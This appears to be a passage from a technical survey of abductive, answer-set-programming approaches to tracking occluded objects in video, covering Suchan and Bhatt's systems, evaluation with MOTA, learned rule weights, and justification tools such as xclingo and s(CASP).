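Here $\Gamma$ is the sensor data, $\Sigma$ is a background theory of how objects in the world affect the sensors, and $\Delta$ describes the objects the robot hypothesises. The formula means that if the background theory is right and these objects are there, the sensors must give these readings. As with any abduction, $\Sigma$ and $\Delta$ must also be consistent.

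Usually several hypotheses pass this test, so the robot needs a way to choose between them. Shanahan gives the example of a block on a table, with two differently coloured halves, one almost hidden in shadow. The lines that the edge detector finds are compatible with the true block, but they fit a block with the wrong base better. Each hypothesis also predicts lines that the detector did not find, which may have been too faint. The system makes the detector more sensitive where those lines should be, and it finds the ones that the true hypothesis predicts but not those that the false one predicts.

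This can reverse a ranking. In one example, two rival hypotheses each predict four features of an image. To score a hypothesis, Shanahan averages the strengths of the features that exceed 0.4 and multiplies by $n/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of features in the average, so that explaining more features earns a higher score. The first hypothesis's features have strengths of 0.36, 0.63, 0.81 and 0.72. Excluding 0.36, the average is 0.72, and multiplying by 3/4 gives 0.54. The second hypothesis's features have strengths of 0.81, 0.72, 0.81 and 0.20, which gives 0.58.

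The second hypothesis is therefore ahead until the system takes the weak features into account. A strength of 0.36 counts as a faint trace of what the first hypothesis predicted, but 0.20 counts as an absence. After repeated adjustments, the first hypothesis ends at 0.80 and the second at 0. Shanahan concedes that zero looks too harsh and attributes it to the use of thresholds.

A missing car should reappear if it is behind the bus, but probably not if it has left the picture. Suchan and Bhatt's later systems use the explanation for a disappearance to help match detections to tracks, but none of their systems makes the detector more sensitive where the car is expected.

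### Tracking first and explaining afterwards

Suchan, Bhatt and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Explanation by High-Level Abduction*, presented an offline system, which finishes tracking the whole video before the logic program starts. If somebody walks behind a pillar, the tracker typically leaves two tracks, one that ends at the pillar and one that begins on the other side. The program then has to explain every start and every end. With $B$ for background knowledge, $H$ for the hypothesis and $O$ for the observations, its formula is

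$$B_{space} \wedge B_{events} \wedge B_{domain} \wedge H \models O$$

The three kinds of background knowledge concern space and time, events, and the subject of the video. $O$ contains the tracks, and $H$ consists of events and beliefs, such as the belief that two tracks belong to the same person or that a face belongs to a particular body.

For the end of a track, the solver has to pick exactly one explanation from a list. It can choose "the shot ended" if the track lasts until then. The other options, with the weights from the published program, are:

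| Explanation | Condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Another object hides it | The other object's track covers the whole gap, and the boxes overlap at both ends of it | 1 |
| The detector misses it for a while | A new track begins within 50 frames | 10 |
| The detector misses it until the shot ends | Fewer than 20 frames remain | 5 |
| It leaves the picture | Its box overlaps the left or right border | 30 |
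| The track was noise | The track is shorter than 10 frames | 500 |
| No explanation | None | 1,000 |

For noise and missed detections, the program multiplies the weight by the number of frames, so a detector failure of ten frames gets a penalty of 100, compared with 10 for one frame. Suchan and colleagues gave hiding a lower penalty because a gap is more likely to be long when something blocks the view than when the detector fails. The weights are a programmer's estimates, like the 1 and 3 in the cyclist program, but here anybody can read the assumption behind them.

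The program also penalises implausible motion. When it joins two tracks across a gap caused by the detector, it adds

$$10\,(v_{before} - 2\,v_{gap} + v_{after})^2$$

for the horizontal direction and again for the vertical one. Suppose a man walks at 5 pixels per frame before and after a gap. If he would also have had to move at 5 pixels per frame during the gap, the penalty is 0. If he would have had to move at 9, it is 10 × (5 − 18 + 5)² = 640, and the solver will look for another way to join the tracks.

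A similar penalty for hidden objects has no effect in the published program, apparently because of a naming mistake. The program sets a weight for `occlusion_vel`, but the rule that should apply it refers to `occludes_vel`. No fact matches that name, so the rule's condition never holds and the solver never adds the penalty. The solver doesn't report an error, because a logic program treats a missing fact as one that can't be derived.

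In one test scene, from Akira Kurosawa's film *The Bad Sleep Well*, one person passes behind another. The program explains the broken tracks as a detector failure from frame 556 to 561, then a period when the person was hidden from 561 to 629, then another detector failure until 634. From this middle event it derives `passing_behind(obj1,obj2,561,629)`. The system joins the pieces into one track and fills the gaps by assuming straight-line motion.

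A scene from *The Grand Budapest Hotel* is more awkward. The published explanation of it includes these two atoms:

```
noise(trk4)
occludes(trk4,trk2,trk6,1490,1495)
```

The published program puts the hiding object first in `occludes`. Read that way, the second atom means that the object of track 4 hid a person between frames 1490 and 1495, while the first means that track 4 was a faulty detection and there was no such object. The rules require a hiding object to have a track throughout the gap, but they don't require it to be real. One more line would exclude the combination:

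```
:- occludes(T,_,_,_,_), noise(T).
```

For this scene, which has 11 tracks, the solver returned 457 optimal answer sets, so optimization narrowed down the possible explanations but did not single one out. Suchan and colleagues suggest applying finer criteria afterwards to choose among the tied explanations.

The big advantage of the offline design is that it can explain why a track ended by using a track that began later on the other side. But a car can't wait until the video ends to work out where a cyclist went. The number of hypotheses also grows exponentially with the number of tracks, so a long video quickly becomes too large for one program to handle.

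### Tracking and explaining together

Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan (2019), in *Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind*, replaced the single large problem with a small one for each frame. The later article with the car and the bus describes the same online system in more detail. Its formula is longer, because it separates the past from the present:

$$B \wedge E_{past} \wedge A_t \wedge E_t \models D_t \wedge P_t \wedge S_t$$

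$B$ is again the background knowledge, and $E_{past}$ lists the events the system accepted in earlier frames. For frame $t$, the solver has to find the matching $A_t$ between detections and tracks, and the new events $E_t$. The right side contains the detections $D_t$, the predicted boxes $P_t$ and the overlap scores $S_t$ for that frame. Given how objects behave and what has happened so far, the matching and the new events account for the current output of the detector and tracker.

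For every frame, the system runs through the same steps:

1. The detector finds the objects in the image.
2. A Kalman filter predicts a box for each existing track.
3. The system calculates the IoU of each predicted box with each detection.
4. The solver chooses one action for every track and every detection.
5. For each track that stops or resumes, the solver also chooses an event that explains it.
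6. The solver keeps the combination with the best score, and the system updates the tracks and adds the new events to the history.

Step 4 uses two choice rules. With shorter variable names, they are:

```
1 { assign(T,D) : det(D) ; resume(T,D) : det(D) ;
    halt(T) ; end(T) ; ignore_trk(T) } 1 :- trk(T).

1 { assign(T,D) : trk(T) ; resume(T,D) : trk(T) ;
    start(D) ; ignore_det(D) } 1 :- det(D).
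```

The first requires exactly one action per track and the second exactly one per detection, so two tracks cannot share a detection. Integrity constraints then remove most of the options. Every track is either active or halted. An active track can only continue with a detection (`assign`) or stop for now (`halt`). A halted track can pick up a detection again (`resume`), end for good, or stay as it is (`ignore_trk`). To continue a track, a detection must have the right class, enough confidence and enough overlap with the predicted box.

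Step 5 resembles the choice rule in the cyclist program:

```
1 { hides_behind(T,U) : trk(U) ; missing_detections(T) } 1 :- halt(T).
```

The program also doesn't follow the formula exactly here. It takes the detections, predictions and overlaps as facts, so every answer set contains them whatever the hypothesis. No published rule derives a missing detection from the car being behind the bus. Instead, the program gets the effect of an explanation by ruling out any answer set in which a track halts without an event from the list.

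### The car and the bus

At frame 235, the online system has six active tracks. The table shows which detection each predicted box overlaps and what the solver does with its track.

| Track | Class | Overlapping detection | IoU | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | traffic light | traffic light | 0.95 | assign |
| 7 | traffic light | traffic light | 0.90 | assign |
| 8 | traffic light | traffic light | 0.99 | assign |
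| 12 | bus | bus | 0.88 | assign |
| 13 | car | bus | 0.03 | halt |
| 15 | person | person | 0.82 | assign |

The detector has found no car. The only detection that the car's predicted box touches is the bus, and we can check the small IoU from the boxes. The car's box (181 by 108 pixels) runs from 904 to 1085 across the picture and from 473 to 581 down it. The detected bus (992 by 333) runs from 8 to 1000 and from 305 to 638. The shared area is 1000 − 904 = 96 pixels wide and, since the bus extends above and below the car, 108 pixels high:

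$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{96 \times 108}{181 \times 108 + 992 \times 333 - 96 \times 108} = \frac{10{,}368}{339{,}516} \approx 0.0305$$

Suchan and colleagues report 0.0302. A shared area one pixel narrower would produce that figure, so the difference probably comes from rounding the coordinates.

The class rule forbids matching the car's track to a detected bus. The scores would rule it out anyway. The solver maximises the total IoU of all matched pairs, which is 4.54 for the five matches in the table. Giving the bus detection to the car's track would replace 0.88 with 0.03 and lower the total to 3.69. So track 13 has no detection, and since it is active, the only action left for it is `halt`. (A sixth detection, a faint traffic light, overlaps none of the tracks. The rules require the solver to start a track for it or ignore it, but the published result lists neither.)

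The solver now needs an event that explains the car's disappearance. It can use `hides_behind` to place the car behind another tracked object only if the predicted boxes of the two tracks overlap and neither object is already out of sight. The car's box overlaps the predicted box of the bus by 59 pixels. It misses the pedestrian's box by 26 pixels and is more than 200 pixels from the nearest traffic light, so the bus is the only object that could be hiding the car.

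The other event, `missing_detections`, passes as well. Its preconditions are that the track is not already interrupted by a detector failure and that the object is not out of sight. Unless the car's track had an earlier interruption, two explanations remain. The published answer is:

```
halt(trk_13)
assign(trk_12,det_1)
occurs_at(hides_behind(trk_13,trk_12),235)
```

The printed code does not show which cost favoured hiding over a detector failure. Suchan and colleagues describe minimising the cost of events in general terms, but their printed cost rules cover only the actions of matching, starting, ending, resuming and ignoring, not `hides_behind` or `missing_detections`. With those rules alone, both explanations would be equally good, and the solver could return either. The full program may contain another cost, since the article prints only selected code. With the offline system's weights,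 a hidden car costs 1 and a detector failure at least 10, so the solver would choose hiding.

The preconditions are also looser than those of the cyclist program, which required the hiding object to be nearer to the camera. Suchan and colleagues name the spatial relation `overlapping_top` but explain it only as overlap. If it means only overlap, a car could satisfy every precondition for being behind the bus when it has actually driven in front of the bus and the detector has missed it.

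In the event calculus, the `hides_behind` event chosen by the solver sets the car's visibility to "not visible" and starts the property `hidden_by(trk_13,trk_12)`, which then persists from frame to frame. While the car is out of sight, no detection is available to resume its halted track, so the solver must end the track or ignore it.

The printed costs favor ending the track over ignoring it. Ignoring a track costs 10 at priority level 3, which outweighs the cost of 5 at level 2 for ending it. Yet the track was still there at frame 268, so something must have prevented the program from ending it. The most likely reason is that ending a track also requires an event. Suchan and colleagues allow objects to leave the scene only at the borders of the picture, and the car disappeared well inside them.

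At frame 268 the detector finds a car again. (Detection numbers start afresh in every frame, so `det_1` is now the car, whereas at frame 235 it was the bus.) Track 13 is halted, so `assign` is not available to it, which leaves these possibilities:

| Actions | Cost at level 3 | Cost at level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Resume track 13 with the new detection | 0 | 1 |
| End track 13 and start a new track | 0 | 10 |
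| Ignore track 13 and start a new track | 10 | 5 |
| End track 13 and ignore the detection | 10 | 5 |
| Ignore both | 20 | 0 |

Resuming is the cheapest, and the published answer includes it, along with an event to explain it:

```
resume(trk_13,det_1)
assign(trk_12,det_2)
occurs_at(unhides_from_behind(trk_13,trk_12),268)
```

The car keeps its identity, and the system can report that it went behind the bus at frame 235 and came out at frame 268. While the car is hidden, the program can reason from the stored property, for example to forecast where the car will reappear.

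Here, too, the printed rules allow more than they should. The rule for `unhides_from_behind` requires that the first object is out of sight and the second is not. Five other tracks meet the second condition at frame 268, so the rule would equally allow the car to have come out from behind a traffic light. The program already contains a fact that would rule out those tracks, `hidden_by(trk_13,trk_12)`, but the printed precondition does not use it. The rule for resuming a track checks the new detection's class and confidence but not its position, so a different car on the far side of the road could be given the hidden car's identity.

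### What joint solving adds

An ordinary tracker assigns identities first, and any later explanation has to use them. If the tracker gives the car a new identity at frame 268, a later program has to detect the mistake and join the two tracks, as the offline system does. The online system allows an assignment only if some event explains it. Suppose a car appears in the middle of the picture. Starting a new track would mean that a new object had entered the scene, which can happen only at the border. If a car that the system has lost sight of could have emerged there, the rules allow the system to resume that car's track but not to start a new one.

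The stored events also constrain one another over time. In a crowd scene, Suchan and colleagues report this sequence:

| Frame | Event |
|---|---|
| 283 | Person 34 goes behind person 16 |
| 293 | Person 34 comes out |
| 296 | Person 37 goes behind person 34 |
| 311 | Person 37 comes out |

The program can explain person 37's disappearance at frame 296 as person 34 hiding them only because it recorded at frame 293 that person 34 was visible again. That event satisfies the precondition that the hiding object be visible. A tracker that only counts unmatched frames does not check this. Suchan and colleagues credit such constraints with reducing noise and improving the tracks.

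How much the events can influence the matching depends on the priority levels. Suchan and colleagues write that the likelihood of an event guides the assignments, but in the printed program the overlap scores are at level 10, above every other optimization term. The solver will therefore accept a very unlikely sequence of events to gain a hundred-thousandth of IoU, unless a precondition forbids it. Terms at the lower levels only break ties between matchings with equal scores at level 10. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from hard rules about what can happen, rather than from graded preferences for likely events.

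Even the hard rules do little to narrow down why a track stopped, because `missing_detections` is nearly always an available explanation. In a motorway scene, the program explains the loss of one track at frame 72 by missing detections and records a recovery at frame 73. That is probably right, but missing detections would explain almost any disappearance, including that of a car that has turned into a driveway. The rules are stricter when a track starts or ends, because the program then requires the object to cross the border of the picture.

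Working frame by frame also has a drawback, because the algorithm adds each frame's events to the history and never revises them. Suppose the detector had missed the car at frame 235 and found it again at 236. If the solver had already chosen `hides_behind`, the history would keep a hiding event that never happened, and the next frame's explanation would have to be consistent with it. The offline system can avoid some of these errors because it requires the boxes to overlap both when the object disappears and when it returns. A vehicle needs an answer immediately, but an accident investigator has the whole recording and could also run an offline analysis.

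### The 2025 release

Suchan, Bhatt and Monsen (2025), in *ASP-Driven Visual Commonsense*, published the first open release of the framework, with code, documentation, tutorials and data. The formula for explanations is unchanged. Most of the changes concern how the networks, the tracker and the solver work together:

| Part | Online system of 2019 | 2025 release |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv3 | YOLOv11 |
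| Appearance of objects | not used for matching | features from FastReID, a re-identification network |
| How rules get network output | as facts, calculated beforehand | as facts, or by calling the network from a rule |
| Solver | Clingo | Clingo or Plingo, a probabilistic extension |

A Python component stores the objects, their tracks and the events so far. For each frame, it predicts positions, writes the facts and passes them to the solver. It then reads the events in the answer set and updates the tracks. A developer can therefore use the framework from a Python program or as part of a robot's software, and can replace the example rules without rebuilding the rest.

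The appearance features are lists of numbers that a network computes from the image of an object, so that two pictures of the same car should give similar lists. To compare them, the framework uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The rules can request this number through a *neural predicate*, an idea that Suchan and colleagues take from NeurASP. In simplified form:

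```
looks_different(A,B,100-S) :- object(A), object(B),
                              @neural(similarity,A,B,S).
```

The `@` makes the solver call outside code, which returns a similarity score S for the two objects. Suchan and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that searches a photograph of elephants for pairs that are placed symmetrically and look alike.

The release also includes a stricter version of the rules for hiding and reappearing. An object can come out from behind another only if `hidden_by` already holds for that pair. The new detection must overlap the object that was in front and lie within range of the tracker's estimated position for the hidden one. In the car-and-bus scene, these conditions would rule out the unrelated car across the road and prevent the traffic lights from counting as hiding places. In Suchan and colleagues' example street scene, the program derives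 that one pedestrian goes behind another at frame 14 and comes out at frame 27.

The rule as printed tests only position. If a blue car stopped behind the bus and a red one came out near the expected spot, the program could treat them as the same car. A condition on appearance would catch many such cases, and a newer extension of the tracker uses appearance features to rank explanations. But then the only explanation for why the two cars counted as different would be a similarity score from a network.

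## Does the added reasoning improve tracking, and how fast is it?

Suchan and colleagues expected their online system to produce better tracks as well as explanations. They compared it with a baseline tracker that did not reason about events, using videos in which people had marked the true boxes and identities. The system's tracks scored one to five percentage points higher on the standard measure.

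### How trackers are scored

That score is *multiple object tracking accuracy* (MOTA), which Bernardin and Stiefelhagen set out in 2008. It adds up three kinds of error over the whole video and divides by the number of true boxes:

$$\mathrm{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{GT}$$

$FN$ is the number of true boxes the tracker missed, and $FP$ is the number of boxes it drew where there was no object. $IDSW$ is the number of identity switches, where the tracker changes the identity it had given an object. $GT$ is the number of true boxes in all frames. If a cyclist is in the picture for 100 frames, and the tracker misses her in 20 of them, draws 5 boxes where there is no object and changes her identity once, MOTA is 1 − 26/100, or 74%. MOTA can fall below zero if the tracker draws enough false boxes.

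Two other measures are often reported with it. MOTP (the P stands for "precision") measures how closely the matched boxes fit the true ones. Fragmentation counts how often the track of a real object breaks off and starts again.

MOTA counts an identity switch as a single error, however long the wrong identity lasts. If the cyclist gets a new identity at frame 51 and the tracker makes no other mistake, MOTA is 99%. IDF1, a newer score, matches each object to the one track that fits it best over the whole video. It would be 50% here, because no single identity covers more than half of her frames. IDF1 is arguably more relevant to a program that reasons about who went behind what, but Suchan and colleagues reported only MOTA and its accompanying measures.

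### Where the gain came from

The tests used three video collections. KITTI contains driving video, and the boxes for it came from the detector YOLOv3. MOT17 and MOT20 show pedestrians, with dense crowds in MOT20, and both come with boxes from an older detector, Faster R-CNN. In each table cell below, the first number is for the baseline and the second is for the system with events.

| Data | MOTA | Missed boxes | False boxes | Identity switches | Fragmentations |
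|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, cars | 45.72% → 50.5% | 11,182 → 10,439 | 785 → 1,311 | 1,097 → 165 | 1,440 → 490 |
| KITTI, pedestrians | 28.71% → 32.57% | 6,119 → 5,477 | 1,261 → 1,899 | 539 → 115 | 833 → 444 |
| MOT17 | 41.4% → 46.2% | 60,164 → 54,421 | 4,877 → 5,195 | 779 → 800 | 741 → 904 |
| MOT20 | 49.5% → 50.7% | 531,529 → 537,427 | 5,271 → 4,120 | 36,560 → 17,658 | 39,874 → 38,346 |

The MOTA gains on KITTI came from different sources for cars and pedestrians. Solving the MOTA formula for $GT$ gives about 24,070 true boxes for cars, so we can work out what each kind of error contributed. Fewer identity switches added 3.9 points and fewer missed boxes added 3.1, while extra false boxes took away 2.2. This is the result one would hope for from a program that keeps track of where a car went. For pedestrians, the extra false boxes cancelled nearly all the gain from fewer missed boxes,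 so the improvement came almost entirely from fewer identity switches.

On MOT17, identity switches did not fall, and tracks broke off more often than before. The whole gain came from missing 5,743 fewer boxes. On MOT20, the system missed more people than the baseline but halved the number of identity switches. This adds only 1.7 points, because MOT20 has more than 1.1 million true boxes. Suchan and colleagues attribute the small gain to the raised camera, because few people are completely hidden behind others from that view.

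Reasoning about hidden objects produces false boxes, probably because the system keeps predicting a position for a car it can't see. If the prediction is close enough to a true box, it counts as a correct match for a car the system would otherwise have missed. If it has drifted, it counts as a false box. MOTP for KITTI cars fell from 76.89% to 74.76%, which fits this explanation, but Suchan and colleagues did not separate predicted boxes from detected ones. The KITTI car videos gained 526 false boxes over 8,008 frames, and a vehicle that mistook one of them for a real car might brake unnecessarily.

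### What the comparison can't separate

The article on driving video does not describe the baseline. It is very probably the method that Suchan and colleagues call naive tracking in their 2025 release, since they give the same MOTA (41.4%) and MOTP (88.0%) for it on MOT17. Naive tracking matches boxes by overlap and does not use events. In the release's example code for this method, a track can only continue with a detection or end in each frame.

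The full system can also halt a track and resume it later, so it differs from the baseline both in remembering lost objects and in having to explain their absence. A tracker that kept every unmatched track for 30 frames without explaining anything would presumably avoid some of the same identity switches. Suchan and colleagues did not test such a tracker, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement comes from the logic and how much from keeping unmatched tracks longer.

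They also scored the system on the collections' training scenes, for which the true boxes are available. The rules were not trained on these scenes, so scoring on them is less of a problem than it would be for a neural network. But people chose the thresholds and costs by hand and could have tuned them to these videos. A score on the separate test scenes would be stronger evidence.

The choice of detector affected tracking much more than the reasoning did. With events switched on, MOTA for KITTI cars was 50.5% with YOLOv3, 37.96% with Faster R-CNN and 30.63% with SSD. The gap between best and worst is about 20 points, roughly four times what the events added. Suchan and colleagues say that they were not aiming to improve tracking, and that matching by overlap alone, without using the image, lowers accuracy.

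### How long a frame takes

To measure speed, they generated artificial scenes with a set number of tracks, many of which overlapped:

| Tracks | Milliseconds per frame | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 42.9 |
| 10 | 31 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 62 | 16.1 |
| 50 | 512 | 1.95 |
| 100 | 3,996 | 0.25 |

Suchan and colleagues write that the system can follow up to 20 objects at 30 frames per second, but they measured 16 frames per second with 20 objects. It runs at about 30 frames per second with 10 objects.

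The program slows down steeply as tracks are added because it considers pairs of tracks. Any track might be hidden behind any other, which makes 90 possibilities for 10 tracks and 9,900 for 100, and the solver also has to match tracks with detections. Going from 50 tracks to 100 roughly quadruples the number of pairs, but the solver takes nearly eight times as long. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in the time the program takes to process one frame with 50 tracks.

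How much this matters depends on how crowded the scene is. KITTI has about three cars per frame, judging by the number of true boxes, and the reasoning ran there at 33.9 frames per second on YOLOv3's detections. That figure excludes the detector, which ran at 45 frames per second. Running the two steps one after the other would take about 52 milliseconds per frame, or 19 frames per second, while running them in parallel would give about 34. MOT17 has about 21 people per frame and MOT20 about 127. At the speed measured for 100 tracks, the MOT20 videos would take around ten hours. The 2025 release reports faster than real-time speed on challenging MOT scenes, without giving a figure, and over 200 frames per second for naive tracking, including the solver. ASP is therefore fast enough for matching boxes, and most of the time goes into reasoning about events.

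### Learning the weights from data

A programmer chose the costs in all of these systems. Le-Phuoc, Eiter and Le-Tuan (2021), at TU Berlin and TU Wien, objected that this requires someone who knows both ASP and the right costs. Their paper, *A Scalable Reasoning and Learning Approach for Neural-Symbolic Stream Fusion*, presents a tracker that learns the costs from labelled video.

Their program has hard rules, which always hold, and soft rules, which an answer may break at a price. One soft rule identifies a detection with an object if it overlaps the box that the object's track predicts. Another does so if the detection looks like an object whose track ended very recently. Each soft rule $r$ has a weight $w_r$, and the probability of an interpretation $M$ depends on the rules it breaks:

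$$P(M) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{r \text{ broken by } M} w_r\Big)$$

Suppose a car appears from behind a van. The appearance rule, with weight 2, identifies it as car 5, and the overlap rule, with weight 1, identifies it as car 8. A hard rule forbids it from being both. Choosing car 5 breaks the overlap rule and scores $e^{-1}$, or 0.368. Choosing car 8 breaks the appearance rule and scores $e^{-2}$, or 0.135. Choosing neither breaks both rules and scores $e^{-3}$, or 0.050. Dividing each score by the sum of all three gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The most probable interpretation is always the one whose broken rules have the lowest total weight, so an ASP solver can find it with ordinary weak constraints.

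To learn the weights, the system counts how often each rule is broken in the interpretation that fits the labelled video, and compares that count with the number expected under the current weights. If the appearance rule is broken 40 times where the current weights predict 55, the rule is more reliable than its weight implies. The system multiplies the difference of 15 by a step size, 0.01 in these experiments, and raises the weight by 0.15. It repeats this until the weights stop changing. Learning took 35 hours for KITTI and 54 hours for a set of traffic-camera videos from the AI City Challenge.

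Le-Phuoc and colleagues also changed how the solver runs. The earlier system starts a new solving process for every frame, whereas theirs keeps the solver's state and updates only the facts that have changed. They compared the result with SORT and with DeepSORT, a version of SORT that also compares the appearance of objects. With YOLOv3 as the detector, they report:

| Tracker | AI City: MOTA | Frames per second | KITTI: MOTA | Frames per second |
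|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 53% | 30 | 51% | 25 |
| DeepSORT | 60% | 5 | 59% | 6 |
| Rules with learned weights | 69% | 27 | 67% | 22 |

DeepSORT is the fairer comparison, since the rules use appearance too. Across three detectors and both data sets, the rules scored 7 to 11 MOTA points higher than DeepSORT. Le-Phuoc and colleagues put the advantage at 5 to 7% in their discussion, which is less than their table shows. IDF1 also rose by 6 to 9 points, so the higher MOTA did not come with worse identity tracking. The solver needed 20 to 45 milliseconds per batch of input, compared with 65 to 95 for the neural networks. These times were measured on a workstation with 20 processor cores and two large graphics cards, while Suchan and colleagues had six cores and one card, so the faster algorithm accounts for only part of the difference in speed.

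These are the best results for rules in this group of experiments, but Le-Phuoc and colleagues did not report a run of the same rules with weights set by hand, which would show what the learning contributed. They trained on 13 of the traffic cameras and tested on the other 12, but do not say how they divided KITTI.

Their 67% on KITTI also isn't directly comparable with the earlier system's 50.5%, although both used YOLOv3. Plain SORT, which has no logic program, already reached 51% in their experiments, so something other than the reasoning must differ between the two set-ups, perhaps the choice of scenes or how the detector was trained.

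Learned weights change how a reader can challenge an explanation. In the offline system, the penalty for a detector failure grows with every frame it lasts, and a reader can dispute the assumption behind that. A learned weight of, say, 1.7 is justified only by having suited the training videos. It may be a better number, but a reader needs the data to challenge it.

### How far behind are they?

Suchan's group has since added learned weights, appearance features and a ranking of the possible explanations (Monsen, Suchan and Bhatt, 2025, *Probabilistic Answer Set Programming Driven Ranking of Dynamic Space-Time Belief Models*). Suchan and colleagues report that this raised MOTA to 62.0% on MOT17.

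The rise from 46.2% to 62.0% doesn't show that ranking explanations added 16 points. The new score comes from a validation split (data held back for checking), while the old one covers all seven training scenes. Suchan and colleagues also don't name the detector behind the 62.0%, and changing the detector moved the score on KITTI by 20 points. Even if the scenes and boxes were identical, appearance features alone might account for much of the rise. DeepSORT, which uses these features but no rules, scored 3 to 8 points higher than SORT in Le-Phuoc and colleagues' tests.

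Trackers without a logic program score much higher. In 2022, Zhang, Sun and colleagues reported a MOTA of 80.3% for their tracker *ByteTrack* on the MOT17 test scenes, at 30 frames per second. Its association step is only slightly more complicated than SORT's. It relies on a strong detector trained on pedestrians and uses low-confidence boxes that other trackers discard. Again the scenes and detectors differ, so the 18-point gap to Monsen and colleagues' result doesn't measure the effect of adding logic. Still, anyone who only wants accurate tracks has little reason to add a logic program.

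Better detectors have not solved the underlying problem. *Structured Inference in Sequential Systems* (Arun, 2026) introduces a tracker called FeatureSORT by noting that people are still hard to follow when they look alike, cross paths or disappear behind one another. None of the comparisons above includes the obvious experiment, which would be to give a current detector's boxes to two trackers that differ only in whether they reason about events.

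### Right tracks with wrong explanations

Suchan and colleagues use MOTA and MOTP to judge how well the explanations describe the motion in a scene, but these scores depend only on boxes and identities. If the detector misses a visible car for one frame and the solver wrongly returns `hides_behind` as the explanation, the track can still resume in the next frame with the same boxes and identity. MOTA would then be no lower than with the right explanation.

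A correct explanation can even lower the score. If a cyclist is behind a van for 20 frames and the data set labels hidden people, a tracker that reports nothing for those frames gets 20 errors, one for each missed box. A program that correctly infers that she is behind the van but places her too far to the left gets 40, because each frame then has both a missed box and a false one.

The forecasts are not measured either. In one of Suchan and colleagues' driving scenes, car 41 disappears at frame 179, and the program infers that it went behind car 3. It predicts that car 41 will reappear at frame 202, 107 pixels farther right and 24 farther down, so that the vehicle could slow in time. But the published forecast has car 41 emerging from behind track 2 rather than car 3. The printed rule for the position also uses the car's horizontal speed for both directions, which would move it as far down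 as to the right. Both are probably misprints, since the forecast position looks sensible. If they were faults in the program, a warning might give the wrong place on the road without changing MOTA.

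## How does a program's conclusion become an explanation a person can read?

When the car disappears behind the bus, the online system's published answer is `occurs_at(hides_behind(trk_13,trk_12),235)`. It omits the reasons, which are spread across the program's rules and the facts for that frame. A separate tool has to find the relevant rules and facts.

The relevant explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. They might ask why the program placed the car behind the bus, why it didn't conclude that the car had left the picture, or why it ranked this hypothesis above a detector failure. If the program returns no answer, they will want to know why. In their 2026 survey of explanation methods for ASP, Eiter and colleagues cover all these questions and conclude that no single tool meets every need.

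### Why did the program conclude this?

A justification answers this question by showing the rules and facts from which the program derived the conclusion, as a tree or graph. The program below is an illustration and much simpler than Suchan and colleagues' own rules, but it uses their boxes for frame 235, given as left, top, right and bottom edges:

```
track(t12,bus).            track(t13,car).
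box(t12,48,294,963,644).   box(t13,904,473,1085,581).
det(d1,bus,99).            matched(t12,d1).

seen(T)       :- matched(T,D), det(D,C,S), track(T,C), S >= 50.
lost(T)       :- track(T,C), not seen(T).
overlaps(T,U) :- box(T,L,A,R,B), box(U,L2,A2,R2,B2), T != U,
                 L < R2, L2 < R, A < B2, A2 < B.
nearer(U,T)   :- box(U,_,_,_,B2), box(T,_,_,_,B), B2 > B.
can_hide(U,T) :- seen(U), overlaps(T,U), nearer(U,T).

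hidden(T,U)   :- lost(T), can_hide(U,T), not missed(T).
missed(T)     :- lost(T), not covered(T).
covered(T)    :- hidden(T,U).
```

Under the last three rules, the car counts as hidden if the detector did not miss it, and as missed if nothing covers it. The program therefore has two answer sets, one with `hidden(t13,t12)` and one with `missed(t13)`.

Cabalar and Muñiz (2023), in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*, define the kind of justification that the tool xclingo produces. Every atom in the answer set gets a node, labelled with one rule that has this atom as its conclusion and whose conditions all hold. Arrows lead to the node from the atoms in those conditions. The graph may not contain a circle, so no atom can support itself. Cabalar and Muñiz prove that every answer set has at least one such graph. For the hidden car, the relevant part is this tree, with the reasons for each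 atom indented below it:

```
hidden(t13,t12)
    lost(t13)
        track(t13,car)
    can_hide(t12,t13)
        seen(t12)
            matched(t12,d1)
            det(d1,bus,99)
            track(t12,bus)
        overlaps(t13,t12)
            box(t13,904,473,1085,581)
            box(t12,48,294,963,644)
        nearer(t12,t13)
            box(t12,48,294,963,644)
            box(t13,904,473,1085,581)
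```

Every branch ends in something that the detector or tracker reported, so a reader can check each step.

But the tree omits the most important observation, that the detector did not find the car. According to the tree, the car is lost because it has a track, which makes no sense on its own. The condition `not seen(t13)` is missing because support graphs include only conditions without `not`.

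*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes the same gap with a program that recommends drugs for heart failure. One recommendation depended partly on there being no evidence that the patient was pregnant or had a history of angioedema, a dangerous swelling. xclingo's justification left out both, though a doctor would want to check them.

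Their own tool, s(CASP), starts from the question and works backwards through the rules. For each rule, it also constructs the conditions under which the rule's conclusion fails, so it can justify a `not` as well. It then prints the tree in English. The programmer can supply a phrase for each kind of atom, such as

```
#pred hidden(T,U) :: '@(T) is hidden behind @(U)'.
```

and the tool fills in the names. With suitable phrases, and without the details of the boxes, the justification for the car would read roughly like this:

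```
track 13 is hidden behind track 12, because
    the tracker has lost track 13, because
        track 13 is a car, and
        there is no evidence that the detector sees track 13.
    track 12 can hide track 13, because
        the detector sees track 12, a bus, with confidence 99, and
        the boxes of track 13 and track 12 overlap, and
        track 12 is nearer to the camera than track 13.
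    there is no evidence that the detector missed track 13, because
        something covers track 13, because
            it is assumed that track 13 is hidden behind track 12.
```

The standard phrases in s(CASP) let a reader tell the two kinds of negation apart without seeing the rules. For `not`, s(CASP) prints "there is no evidence that", and for the minus sign, which requires positive proof, it prints "it is not the case that".

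The reasoning in the last two lines is circular. The car is hidden because the detector didn't miss it, and the detector didn't miss it because we assume the car is hidden. ASP allows such circles because programs use them to express choices. But this means the justification shows only that the hypothesis fits the facts. The other answer set has an equally sound justification for `missed(t13)`.

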